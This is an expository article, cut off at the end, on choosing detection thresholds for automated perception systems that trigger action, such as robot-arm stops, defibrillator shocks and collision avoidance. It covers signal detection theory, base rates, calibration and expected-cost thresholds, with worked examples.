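# Setting detection thresholds for AI perception that triggers action directly

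## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detection threshold is the score above which an automatic system treats a hazard as present. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when the heart's rhythm looks enough like a lethal arrhythmia. An emergency braking system brakes when its sensors give strong enough evidence of an obstacle, and gun-detection software sends an alert when part of a camera image looks enough like a weapon. The strength of the evidence varies, but the response is mostly all-or-nothing, so somebody has to choose how much evidence should trigger it. A low threshold makes the device react to harmless things, while a high one makes it miss dangerous ones. The choice matters more when the device acts by itself, because nobody checks the evidence before the shock or the emergency stop.

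### A camera beside a robot arm

*A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025) describes a small, complete system of this kind. A camera films the space around an industrial robot arm that works close to people. In each frame, a compact object-detection neural network called YOLOv8n proposes boxes that might contain something. For each box, the network produces a raw number *l* for each of 80 object classes, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−l) converts each number to a value between 0 and 1. The largest value is the box's score. If the score exceeds 0.65 and belongs to the class "person", the system treats a person as present.

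The robot responds to detections without human confirmation. It stops when the detector finds a person in the middle half of the frame. If the person is in the outer quarters, the robot slows, taking about ten seconds over a movement that normally takes five. It returns to normal speed after three seconds without a detection.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the camera gives each frame a single **score**, which is higher when a person seems more likely to be in the machine's path. The **threshold** is the score above which the system reports a person. If a person is there, a score above the threshold is a **hit** and a score below it is a **miss**. If nobody is there, a score above the threshold, perhaps caused by a coat on a chair, is a **false alarm**, and a score below it is a **correct rejection**.

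The score measures how much the scene looks like it contains a person, not how much danger anyone is in. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a robot's detection confidence explained 9.1% of the variation in risk from one control cycle to the next, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. The robot detected people with an average confidence of 0.87 at an average distance of 0.91 metres, and cabinets with an average confidence of 0.61 at about the same range. A rule that widened the safety margin as confidence fell would have kept the robot further from the cabinets than from the people. The robot-arm system partly avoids this problem by using position to choose between slowing and stopping, and the score only to decide whether someone is there.

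### Two overlapping distributions

The standard account of such decisions is signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a walk on a foggy night. You think you hear footsteps and see a vague outline ahead. This evidence adds up to a single strength, which tends to be high when someone is there and low when no one is, but it varies with the fog, the person's footwear and your nervous system. The evidence from a camera varies too, because people crouch, turn sideways or stand half behind a pallet, and some empty scenes contain things shaped like people.

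When plotted, a detector's scores from many scenes with a person and many without form two humps, one for each kind of scene. The humps nearly always overlap. If they didn't, any threshold in the gap between them would give perfect performance. The **hit rate** is the share of the "person" hump above the threshold, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of the "empty" hump above it.

Two numbers then describe a detector in use. **Discriminability**, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the humps, in standard deviations. The **criterion**, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point where the humps cross. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, show how to get both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

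d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the detector is biased against declaring a person, and a negative c means the opposite. Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, while psychologists use it for d′.

If a camera has d′ = 2, its scores can be scaled to average 0 for empty scenes and 2 for scenes with a person, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The two score distributions then cross at 1.

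With the threshold at that crossing, c = 0, the camera catches 84% of people and raises a false alarm in 16% of empty scenes. The formulas recover the original separation, since z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 1 − (−1) = 2. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation, to c = +1, cuts false alarms to 2.3% of empty scenes but also cuts the hit rate to 50%. Lowering it from 0 to −1 raises the hit rate to 98%, but the camera then raises a false alarm in half of all empty scenes.

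d′ stays at 2 wherever the threshold is set. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it doesn't change how well the camera can tell a person from an empty scene. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the only way to increase hits and reduce false alarms together is to reduce the overlap between the two distributions. That takes a better sensor, better training or more evidence about the same scene.

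The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. At d′ = 0 the curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are always equal, and a larger d′ bows it towards the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, while changing the curve itself requires a change in discriminability. The area under the curve is the probability that the camera gives a scene with a person a higher score than a scene without one. At d′ = 2 it is 0.92.

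People long confused a detector's sensitivity with its criterion, the threshold at which it responds, and this had practical consequences. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that this was partly because the radiologists used different criteria. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion drifts rather than because their eyes get worse, and a remedy for one problem would not fix the other. With any detector, a disappointing hit rate alone doesn't show whether the detector is poor or is decent but has its threshold in the wrong place.

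### How far to trust the bell curves

The formulas assume that both humps are normal distributions of equal width. When that fails, the calculated d′ changes with the threshold even though the overlap hasn't changed. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption, and testing it requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds on the same detector. Real systems violate it, including the three language models that Cacioli (2026) tested on factual questions in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. The d′ = 2 camera is only an illustration, and the numbers for an actual camera have to come from its own scores.

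In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 pedestrian detectors for car cameras, 11 runs of each of four designs. They picked out the pedestrians who matter most, those in clear view and within 22 metres, which is roughly the distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h. For each detector, they looked for the highest threshold that gave the fewest misses among these 348 people.

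That threshold varied greatly between training runs of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. A threshold that suits one copy may therefore not suit the next, so developers have to set it for each copy after training. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed someone at the lowest threshold tested, 0.01. Catching the nearby pedestrians also produced many false alarms. Even in the best case, there were 0.48 "ghost" detections per image, or about one report of a nonexistent pedestrian for every two images.

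The detector with that best figure came from the design with the worst average score on the usual benchmark. The benchmark averages the miss rate over nine settings and puts most of the weight on the middle of the curve, where the detectors are close together. They differ most at the ends, where a safety system may well have to run. This seems a good reason to distrust any single summary number, including d′, when choosing a detector that will trigger action. The relevant figures are the two error rates at the threshold in use.

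### Rare hazards and precision

Hit rates and false-alarm rates don't depend on how often people walk into the robot's path. But someone who watches the robot stop also wants to know how often there is really a person there when it does. The share of declared hazards that are real is the detector's **precision**, and it depends heavily on the **base rate**, the share of all cases that are real hazards.

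Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a person. Out of 100,000 scenes, 100 contain a person and 99,900 are empty. The camera with d′ = 2 then performs as follows.

| Criterion c | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98 | 2 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 84 | 16 | about 15,850 | 0.5% |
| +1 | 50 | 50 | about 2,270 | 2% |

At the neutral setting, about 199 of every 200 detections are false. The strict setting quadruples the precision, but only to about one in fifty, and it misses half the people. If the threshold were raised until half the detections were real, the camera would catch only one or two people in every hundred. To reach that precision while still catching 84% of people, it would need a d′ of about 4.1 instead of 2.

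Even better detectors can produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) works through an invented air cargo screener that catches 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless items (a d′ of about 2.9). She runs 10,100 items through it, 100 of them dangerous. It declares 590 threats, of which 90 are real, so the precision is 15%. She argues that developers and operators quarrel over such systems because they look at different numbers, though both have their facts right. Developers are pleased with the 90% and 5% rates, while operators have to deal with alarms that are right only 15% of the time.

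A designer can also change the base rate, and Cazares does this to improve the screener's precision. She sends only the 590 suspicious items to a second, more expensive machine, which raises the base rate from 1% to about 15%. The second machine catches 98% of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 4%, so 88 of its 108 alarms are real threats. Precision rises to 81%. However, the second machine misses two more threats, and no later stage can recover the ten that the first machine let through.

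Cameras pose a further difficulty because "harmless cases" in video don't come in natural units. Cargo items can be counted. Cazares contrasts them with a detector that scans a road for buried bombs, where the number of times it correctly finds nothing depends on whether one divides the road into stretches of ten metres or one centimetre. Video has the same problem with frames, since doubling the frame rate doubles the number of chances to be correctly silent. For a continuous detector, the number of false alarms per hour or per kilometre is usually less misleading than a rate per harmless case.

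It can also be more sobering. Let the d′ = 2 camera take one independent look per second at an empty workspace, and let each false alarm hold the robot back for three seconds, like the buffer in the robot-arm system. At c = 0 that makes about 570 false alarms an hour, and the robot spends roughly 40% of its time slowed or stopped for nobody. At c = +1 there are about 80 an hour and the share is 7%. (Real frames aren't independent. The coat on the chair is still there a second later, so real false alarms come in runs.)

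### When a score is a probability

A detector has good **calibration** when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 65% of the scenes it scores at 0.65 contain a person. A score of 0.65 from such a detector can be read as a 65% chance that someone is there. Converting a detector's raw output to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration.

A detector can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. A camera that gave every scene a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated in the workplace above, but useless, because it would give a person and an empty floor the same score. Cacioli makes the same point about language models, where the usual calibration measure can look excellent for a model whose confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, halving every score from a good detector would leave its ROC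 curve unchanged, because the ranking of scenes would stay the same, but its probabilities would be wrong.

Calibration is also fragile in a way that matters for thresholds: it belongs to a detector together with a base rate. The rule that connects them is Bayes' rule, which in Landy's treatment takes this form:

odds of a hazard, given the score = likelihood ratio × odds of a hazard beforehand

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given score occurs when a person is present than when no one is. If engineers calibrate a camera on footage in which half the scenes contain a person, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.65 means odds of 0.65 to 0.35 and a likelihood ratio of about 1.86. If they then install the camera where one scene in 1,000 contains a person, the same score means odds of 1.86 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.2%, even though the camera and its d′ have not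 changed. For a true probability of 65%, the threshold would have to rise from 0.65 to above 0.999.

Good calibration does not determine where the threshold belongs either. That takes a separate calculation, based on how bad each of the two errors would be. If stopping a heavy machine causes little disruption, a 0.2% chance that a person is in its path may be ample reason to stop it.

### Informing, prompting and acting

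The consequences of an error depend partly on what a detection triggers. A detection can inform a person, as when a screen draws a box around a figure in the robot's workspace and leaves the viewer to interpret it. It can prompt a person to act, as when an alarm on the cargo screener sends trained staff to open a package. It can also trigger action directly, as when the robot stops. ISO 21815-1, a standard on collision warning and avoidance for earth-moving machines, lists similar functions separately: detecting objects, warning the operator and intervening automatically (International Organization for Standardization, 2022).

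The same camera and scores can serve all three uses, but a false alarm has a different effect in each. On the screen, it adds a stray box. At the cargo screener, it leads staff to do a search that finds nothing. When the system acts by itself, the false alarm becomes a **false action**, a physical or institutional act taken when there is no hazard. The robot arm loses a few seconds, while a person with an implanted defibrillator receives an unnecessary electric shock to the heart.

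## The threshold that minimises expected cost

Stopping the robot arm needlessly does far less harm than missing a person, whose hand the arm may crush. The arm should therefore stop even when the estimated probability that someone is there is well below 100%, and a short calculation gives the threshold.

Suppose the detector gives a scene a probability p of containing a hazard. Write C_M for the cost of a miss and C_FA for the cost of a false alarm. If the system does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability p, so doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M. ("Expected" means the average over many such scenes.) If it acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Acting is the cheaper choice when

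p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

The two sides are equal at

p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

so p* is the threshold. It depends only on the **cost ratio**, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. When the two errors cost the same, p* is 50%. When a miss costs 9 times as much it is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%.

Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, so their classifiers use a threshold of 50%, as Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. This threshold is right only if both errors are equally bad. If one error is worse than the other, it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility, for example by refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

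*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it for electronic signals in 1954. Landy cites Green and Swets's 1966 book on signal detection for the "ideal observer", who always picks the response with the best expected value. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives physicians a version with two thresholds, derived from the benefits and risks of a treatment and the reliability and risks of a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats at once above the higher one.

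### Costing all four outcomes

The short formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. The full formula uses what Elkan calls a cost matrix, which assigns a cost to every combination of action and true state.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C_H (hit) | C_FA (false alarm) |
| Do nothing | C_M (miss) | C_CR (correct rejection) |

The same comparison of expected costs then gives

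p* = (C_FA − C_CR) / [(C_FA − C_CR) + (C_M − C_H)]

Here C_FA − C_CR is the extra cost of acting when there is no hazard, and C_M − C_H is the cost avoided by acting when there is one.

The more harm an action would prevent, the lower its threshold should be, but many protective actions prevent only part of the harm. Suppose a miss costs 99 units, a false alarm costs 1, and emergency braking halves the damage, so that a hit still costs 49.5. Braking then saves 49.5 units instead of the full 99, and p* rises from 1% to about 2%. An action that would prevent little harm needs stronger evidence, even when the hazard is severe.

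In the extreme case, where the action can't help at all, C_M equals C_H, p* is 100%, and the system should do nothing however certain the disaster is. A real example is ACAS X, described in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses instructions from a table that engineers compute in advance, with a large cost for a collision and smaller costs for giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A simplified version of the table gives no instruction in a region just before impact, because neither climbing nor descending would avoid the collision.

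The matrix is easy to fill in incorrectly because every entry has to be measured from the same baseline. A robot's emergency stop takes the same few seconds whether or not someone is there, so that time counts as a cost of hits as well as false alarms. If a miss costs 2 units and any stop costs 1, leaving the stop out of the hit entry gives a threshold of 33% instead of the correct 50%. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a stop, the correction only raises the threshold from 1% to 1.01%, so the example below ignores it.

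Elkan found a baseline error in the cost matrix published with a well-known set of German loan applications. The matrix assigns a cost of 1 unit to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same money in both cases. The error doesn't change the threshold, because refusal has the lower expected cost under both the faulty matrix and a corrected one when the chance of default exceeds one in six. It does distort comparisons of total cost. In Elkan's example, the results for two groups of four customers differ by 8 units under any consistent method, but by 6 under the published matrix.

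### The d′ = 2 camera again

A threshold on probability is no use to a detector that produces only raw scores. Bayes' rule, in the form given in the previous section, turns it into a threshold on the likelihood ratio. With π for the base rate, the system should act when that ratio exceeds

β* = ((1 − π)/π) × (C_FA/C_M)

If the two score distributions are bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln β*/d′. Because of the logarithm, the base rate and the costs contribute separate terms that add together. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, whose criterion should be stricter because bombs are very rare but more lenient because missing one is disastrous.

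As an example, the camera from the previous section, with d′ = 2, watches a workspace where one scene in 1,000 contains a person, and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Then p* is 1% and β* is 999/99, or about 10, so the arm should stop only for scores that are at least ten times as likely with a person there as without. The natural logarithm of β* is 2.31, and dividing it by d′ gives c ≈ 1.16. The table compares this setting with three others over 100,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a person, with costs in units of one false alarm.

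| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cost per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 100 | 0 | 0.099 |
| c = 1.16 | 56 | about 1,550 | 0.071 |
| c = 0 (neutral) | 16 | about 15,850 | 0.174 |
| Always stop | 0 | 99,900 | 0.999 |

A threshold of 1% misses 56% of the people, even though it seems low enough to trigger action too readily. An average scene has only a 0.1% chance of containing anyone, so the evidence from the camera must multiply the odds by ten to reach 1%. With d′ = 2, the evidence is often weaker than that even when a person is present.

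The neutral threshold catches 84 people out of 100 and is still worse than having no detector. Acting on a detector's alarms beats never acting only if the savings from hits exceed the waste from false alarms, which works out as

hit rate / false-alarm rate > β*

At the neutral setting, c = 0, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate 16%, a ratio of 5.3, well short of 10. The arm would make about 15,850 needless stops to prevent 84 accidents worth 99 stops each. A miss would have to cost about 188 times as much as a false alarm for this setting to break even with no detector, and 999 times as much for it to be the best setting.

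Anyone who finds 56 misses in 100 intolerable can therefore either conclude that a miss is much worse than 99 false stops or buy a better camera. With d′ = 3 and the same costs, the best threshold misses only 23% of people, and the cost per scene falls to 0.035, which is 65% less than with no detector. The best threshold for the d′ = 2 camera saves 28%.

A manufacturer therefore can't set the threshold permanently, because the same camera needs a different setting on a heavier robot or in a busier aisle. For this camera, each tenfold rise in the cost ratio lowers the best c by 1.15. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can reset its threshold when the stakes change.

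### What the calculation takes for granted

The argument for p* assumes that the detector's probabilities are correct, that the costs of errors are known, that costs to different people can be added together, that each case can be decided separately, and that average cost is the right quantity to minimise.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show that a detector needs good calibration only at the threshold. Errors elsewhere on the scale change no decisions, as long as cases that score above p* have a true probability above it and cases that score below p* have a true probability below it. If the base rate is uncertain, the detector needs good calibration across the whole range where the threshold might fall. For a detector that ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan recommends testing cut-offs on real data to find the best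 one.

A wrong base rate increases the expected cost far more. Suppose engineers calibrate the camera on footage split evenly between hazardous and empty scenes, then install it in this workspace with its threshold at a displayed probability of 1%. It will stop the arm for 90% of empty scenes, at a cost of 0.90 per scene, about 13 times the lowest achievable. Correcting the probabilities for the new base rate works only if, as Elkan specifies, the frequency of hazards has changed but the hazards and the harmless cases still look the same as before.

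The true base rate of a rare hazard may be unknown, so it helps to know which way to err. On the camera's numbers, overestimating the base rate tenfold leads to the neutral threshold and an expected cost of 0.174, while underestimating it tenfold gives only 0.090. If a miss is as bad as 9,990 false alarms instead of 99, underestimating becomes the worse error, with an expected cost of 1.74 against 0.91 for overestimating and a best achievable 0.72. It is therefore safer to err towards a lenient threshold only when always acting has a lower expected cost than never acting. When never acting has the lower expected cost, it is safer to err towards a strict threshold.

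The people in charge often can't or won't state the costs. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the cost ratio behind their choices, or unaware of it. Letting users choose the threshold by feel doesn't solve this. In the experiment in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, every group set the threshold of a fault indicator badly. The group that came closest to the optimum knew how likely a fault was, both when the indicator reported one and when it didn't. Information about how often the indicator caught real faults helped less.

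The formula also works in reverse, since a probability threshold of p* implies that a miss is (1 − p*)/p* times as costly as a false alarm. According to *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would start blood-thinning treatment on a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lung if the patient couldn't have the definitive test. They act as if the benefit of treating a real clot were 9 to 19 times the harm of treating a healthy patient. The robot arm in the previous section stops at a score above 0.65. If that score were a true probability, the threshold would imply that a false stop is nearly twice as bad as running into a person. Presumably nobody believes that, and the 0.65 was not derived from costs.

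The cost of a miss also varies with the situation. In the road model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of a perception failure does more harm on open road than at an intersection when the car is going fast, but more harm at the intersection when it is going slowly. The formula can handle this if the threshold varies from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, the threshold depends on the size of the payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is honest. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%.

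Costs that vary but are measurable make the calculation longer. Costs that nobody can measure are a more serious problem. Katz and colleagues write that engineers working on ACAS X, for example, have to tune its penalties carefully to balance safety against unnecessary instructions. The numbers in its matrix are only partly estimates of harm, and partly settings that produce acceptable behaviour.

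### Adding up costs that fall on different people

A missed arrhythmia and a needless shock both harm the patient with the implanted defibrillator, so the patient's own view of how bad each one is can reasonably set the ratio. With a school's gun detector, a false alarm harms the student whom the police stop, while everyone in the building benefits from a low threshold. *Decision Theory in Medicine* uses a 1967 classification that places statistical decision theory under choices by individuals, and choices for groups under moral philosophy, welfare economics and other fields. The derivation of p* belongs to the theory of individual choice, but setting the threshold for a public detector is a choice for a group.

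The best-known objection to adding up small losses comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A worker at a television station is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful shocks, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. The harm from a false alarm is often small, like each viewer's loss. Lowering the camera's threshold from c = 1.16 to c = 0 would protect 40 more people per 100,000 scenes but cause about 14,300 more stops, or 355 for each extra person protected. Under the formula, this change isn't worthwhile, because 355 is more than 99. Someone who thinks that no number of three-second delays can outweigh a crushed hand would still lower the threshold.

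But that person can't consistently stop at c = 0. The next step down also protects somebody in exchange for mere delays, and so does each one after that, until the arm never moves. The usual defence of adding up costs across people is that nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt. If the same workers bear the delays and run the risk, each of them may prefer the threshold that minimises expected cost for their own sake, just as people drive to work despite a small risk of a crash. This argument seems right for the robot arm but is much less convincing for the gun detector, especially if the software mistakes some students' belongings for weapons more often than others'. A cost ratio that is right for the school as a whole can still be unfair to the students who keep getting stopped.

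### Errors that come in runs

The formula applies to each scene separately, but in video the cost of an error depends on how long it lasts. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects her in the next, the miss does almost no harm, but if it misses her throughout the car's approach, she may die. A phantom obstacle may go unnoticed if it lasts for one frame, but it slows the car down if it persists.

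Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure each error over its whole duration. For a phantom, an object that the detector reports but that isn't there, they add up the speed the car would needlessly lose. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment. In one recording, a phantom vehicle stayed roughly 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded a gentle 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but the lost speed added up to 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. In another, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking needed peaked at 2.4 m/s².

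Across two large driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the researchers' chosen thresholds for a critical error. These are calculations on recorded drives, in which no car reacted to the errors. They still suggest that assigning every wrong frame the same fixed cost gives most of the weight to errors that hardly matter. For the formula to work on video, each "case" has to be a whole encounter, with a cost for getting it wrong. Even then, the encounters may not be independent, because people who have experienced many false alarms respond differently to the next one.

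### Capping the false-alarm rate

When nobody can agree on costs, one can use the **Neyman–Pearson** rule, which fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then gets as many hits as possible within it. To apply the rule, one lowers the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. The calculation needs neither costs nor a base rate. Swets and colleagues consider the rule suitable when one can say that a certain false-alarm rate, such as 10%, is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

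The rule of capping false alarms and minimising misses works best when the cap comes from a real limit, such as the number of packages that a team can open in a day. The rule can also be reversed, to cap misses and minimise false alarms. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, apply both versions to detectors in cars. They say that the costs of the two errors are hard to define, so they let the user set a budget for one error instead. Their program discards detections that the network is too uncertain about. If the budget allows it to lose 5% of the correct detections, it finds the cut-off that removes the most false ones. On three driving datasets, it recognised 36 to 60% more failures than conventional approaches.

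Choosing a cap on false alarms also sets a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, though whoever chooses the cap may not notice. With a 1% cap, the d′ = 2 camera detects 37% of people, and this setting minimises expected cost if a miss is about 70 times as costly as a false alarm. With a 5% cap, it detects 64%, and the implied ratio is about 275. A cap can still be useful, because a committee may agree on 5% when it could never agree on what an injury is worth, but the members should check the implied ratio before they approve it.

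A fixed cap also does not adjust to changes in the base rate. If ten times as many people start walking through the workspace, the expected-cost threshold drops from c = 1.16 to c = 0, but the threshold set by the cap stays the same. A strict threshold can also delay the alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared ways of setting the threshold for an alarm that warns when a robot is about to fail at a task. Thresholds with a guaranteed bound on false alarms produced far fewer false alarms, but their alarms came so much later that they were closer to detecting failures than predicting them.

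Designers can also cap the accident rate itself. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) starts from an acceptable probability of failure for the whole machine and uses simulation to find which detector characteristics would meet it. This limits the outcome people care about, but it requires a trustworthy simulator. A given detector usually can't keep both false alarms and missed detections below chosen limits unless it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both error rates this way among the cases the classifier does decide, which leaves the undecided cases for a person or another system to handle.

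### Weighting the worst outcomes

A policy that costs 1 unit every day has the same expected cost as one that costs 1,000 units on one day in a thousand. But if the bad day destroys the plant, there are no later days to average out the loss. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the general point that an expected value ignores the shape and the tail of the distribution.

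**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes, say the worst 5%. *RCSP* (2026), a method for steering robots among moving obstacles, estimates it by simulating many futures for each possible command, sorting them by risk and averaging the riskiest few. A smaller fraction gives a more pessimistic estimate, and when the fraction includes every outcome, CVaR is the ordinary average.

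For a single yes-or-no decision with fixed costs, CVaR offers no cautious setting between the expected-cost threshold and always stopping. Applied scene by scene to the d′ = 2 camera, it gives exactly the expected-cost threshold as long as the tail covers more than about 7% of scenes. With any narrower tail, the best policy is to stop for every scene, because the worst possible outcome is then a false stop. CVaR is more useful when harms vary in size or build up over a sequence of decisions, as they do for a robot crossing a crowded room.

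ACAS X uses a related rule in the rare case of an encounter with several aircraft at once. It calculates the expected result of each manoeuvre against each aircraft separately, then picks the manoeuvre whose worst result is best. Adding up the results would let a comfortable distance from one aircraft offset a dangerous approach to another.

### An experiment with simulated aircraft

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) tried accounting for consequences in a detector's training instead of its threshold. The detector, a YOLOv5 image network trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, was used to find other aircraft in images from a camera on a simulated aircraft. A controller loosely modelled on ACAS X then determined whether the aircraft would climb, descend or carry on.

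The researchers calculated how much a miss would matter in each situation, using the CVaR of the costs that would follow. A miss matters most when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision. When the collision is unavoidable, the miss makes no difference, for the same reason that p* is 100% for a futile action. They then used these figures to penalise risky misses during training and to generate more training images of the situations where a miss matters most.

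The detectors were tested in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft took no action. The extra images reduced near-collisions by 33% compared with ordinary training, and both methods together reduced them by 37%. The penalty alone helped only slightly. On a separate set of images, the hit rate rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79, so the improvement didn't come from a lower threshold. The new detector missed about as many aircraft as the old one, but fewer of the misses came at moments when a detection would have prevented a collision.

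The test was narrow. The aircraft flew towards each other in nearly head-on straight lines, and the researchers trained each kind of detector only three times. They counted near-collisions but not needless manoeuvres, reasoning that false alarms affect efficiency, not collision risk. A smaller experiment in the same paper, with a camera-guided pendulum that a motor had to keep upright, shows the danger of too much pessimism. The pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 steps out of 500 with ordinary training and for up to 492 with the risk penalty, but only 391 at the most pessimistic setting. The researchers suggest that if one always assumes the worst, failure may look unavoidable everywhere, so accurate perception seems to gain nothing.

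Later work filled some of the gaps. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides 72,000 labelled images and a simulator that records both how often the system gives an instruction and how often aircraft nearly collide, so a detector can't look safe just by raising the alarm constantly. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) describes perception models fine-tuned with rewards for the safety of the whole system, which beat ordinary ones in simulation. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports successful flight tests of camera-only collision avoidance, with real aircraft closing at up to 144 km/h.

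*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) departs furthest from minimising average cost. Its controller acts as if the riskiest situation consistent with the detector's report were true. The method uses no cost ratio or base rate, and the paper proves that it keeps the system within its safe limits. The proof assumes that engineers have correctly described how wrong the detector can be, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than they allowed for.

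## What changes when a detection acts by itself

A false alarm on a screen takes a moment of someone's attention, and repeated false alarms reduce trust in later ones. When a detection triggers an action by itself, a false alarm does harm directly. If an implanted defibrillator mistakes a harmless rhythm for a lethal one, it shocks the patient whether or not anyone believes the device. The rule for choosing the best threshold stays the same, but the value it uses for the harm of a false alarm can be far larger.

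When a person has to respond, false alarms can also lead to misses, because a nurse who has stopped believing a monitor may arrive late at a real emergency. An automatic device treats the next arrhythmia just as promptly after fifty false detections as after none. But it also acts on the next false detection, because no skeptical nurse checks it first.

### One detector, three actions

Suppose a detector estimates, for each episode of fast heartbeat, the probability that the rhythm is lethal. An engineer could have it turn on a light at the nurses' station, send small pulses into the heart, or deliver a painful shock.

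Suppose the nurse's wasted glance at the light does 1 unit of harm, a needless stimulation 10 and a needless shock 250. When the rhythm really is lethal, the light and the mild stimulation each prevent 500 units of harm on average, because the light helps only if someone comes in time and the stimulation often fails. The shock prevents 1,000, after subtracting the harm it does itself. The threshold p* is the harm from a needless action divided by the sum of that harm and the harm prevented. The last two columns assume a detector with d′ = 2 and a lethal rhythm in one spell out of ten.

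| Action | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if needed | Threshold p* | Lethal spells that trigger it | Harmless spells that trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 84% |
| Mild stimulation | 10 | 500 | 2% | 97% | 44% |
| Shock | 250 | 1,000 | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Every row uses the same detector, but a threshold that works well for an alarm can make an automatic device worse than one that never acts. If a manufacturer used the light's threshold to trigger the shock, the average loss would be about 190 units per spell, compared with 100 for a device that never shocked anyone and 46 for one with the right threshold.

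Counting only a single glance probably understates the harm of a false light, because it leaves out the nurse's later distrust. If each false light also slows the nurse's future responses, and that adds another 9 units of harm, the light needs the same threshold as the stimulator.

### Undoing an action, or starting with a small one

Reversibility limits the harm a false action can do. A robot arm can start moving again after a false stop, but the system can't take back an electric shock. All else being equal, the threshold should be lower for an action that the system can withdraw if the next reading contradicts the detection.

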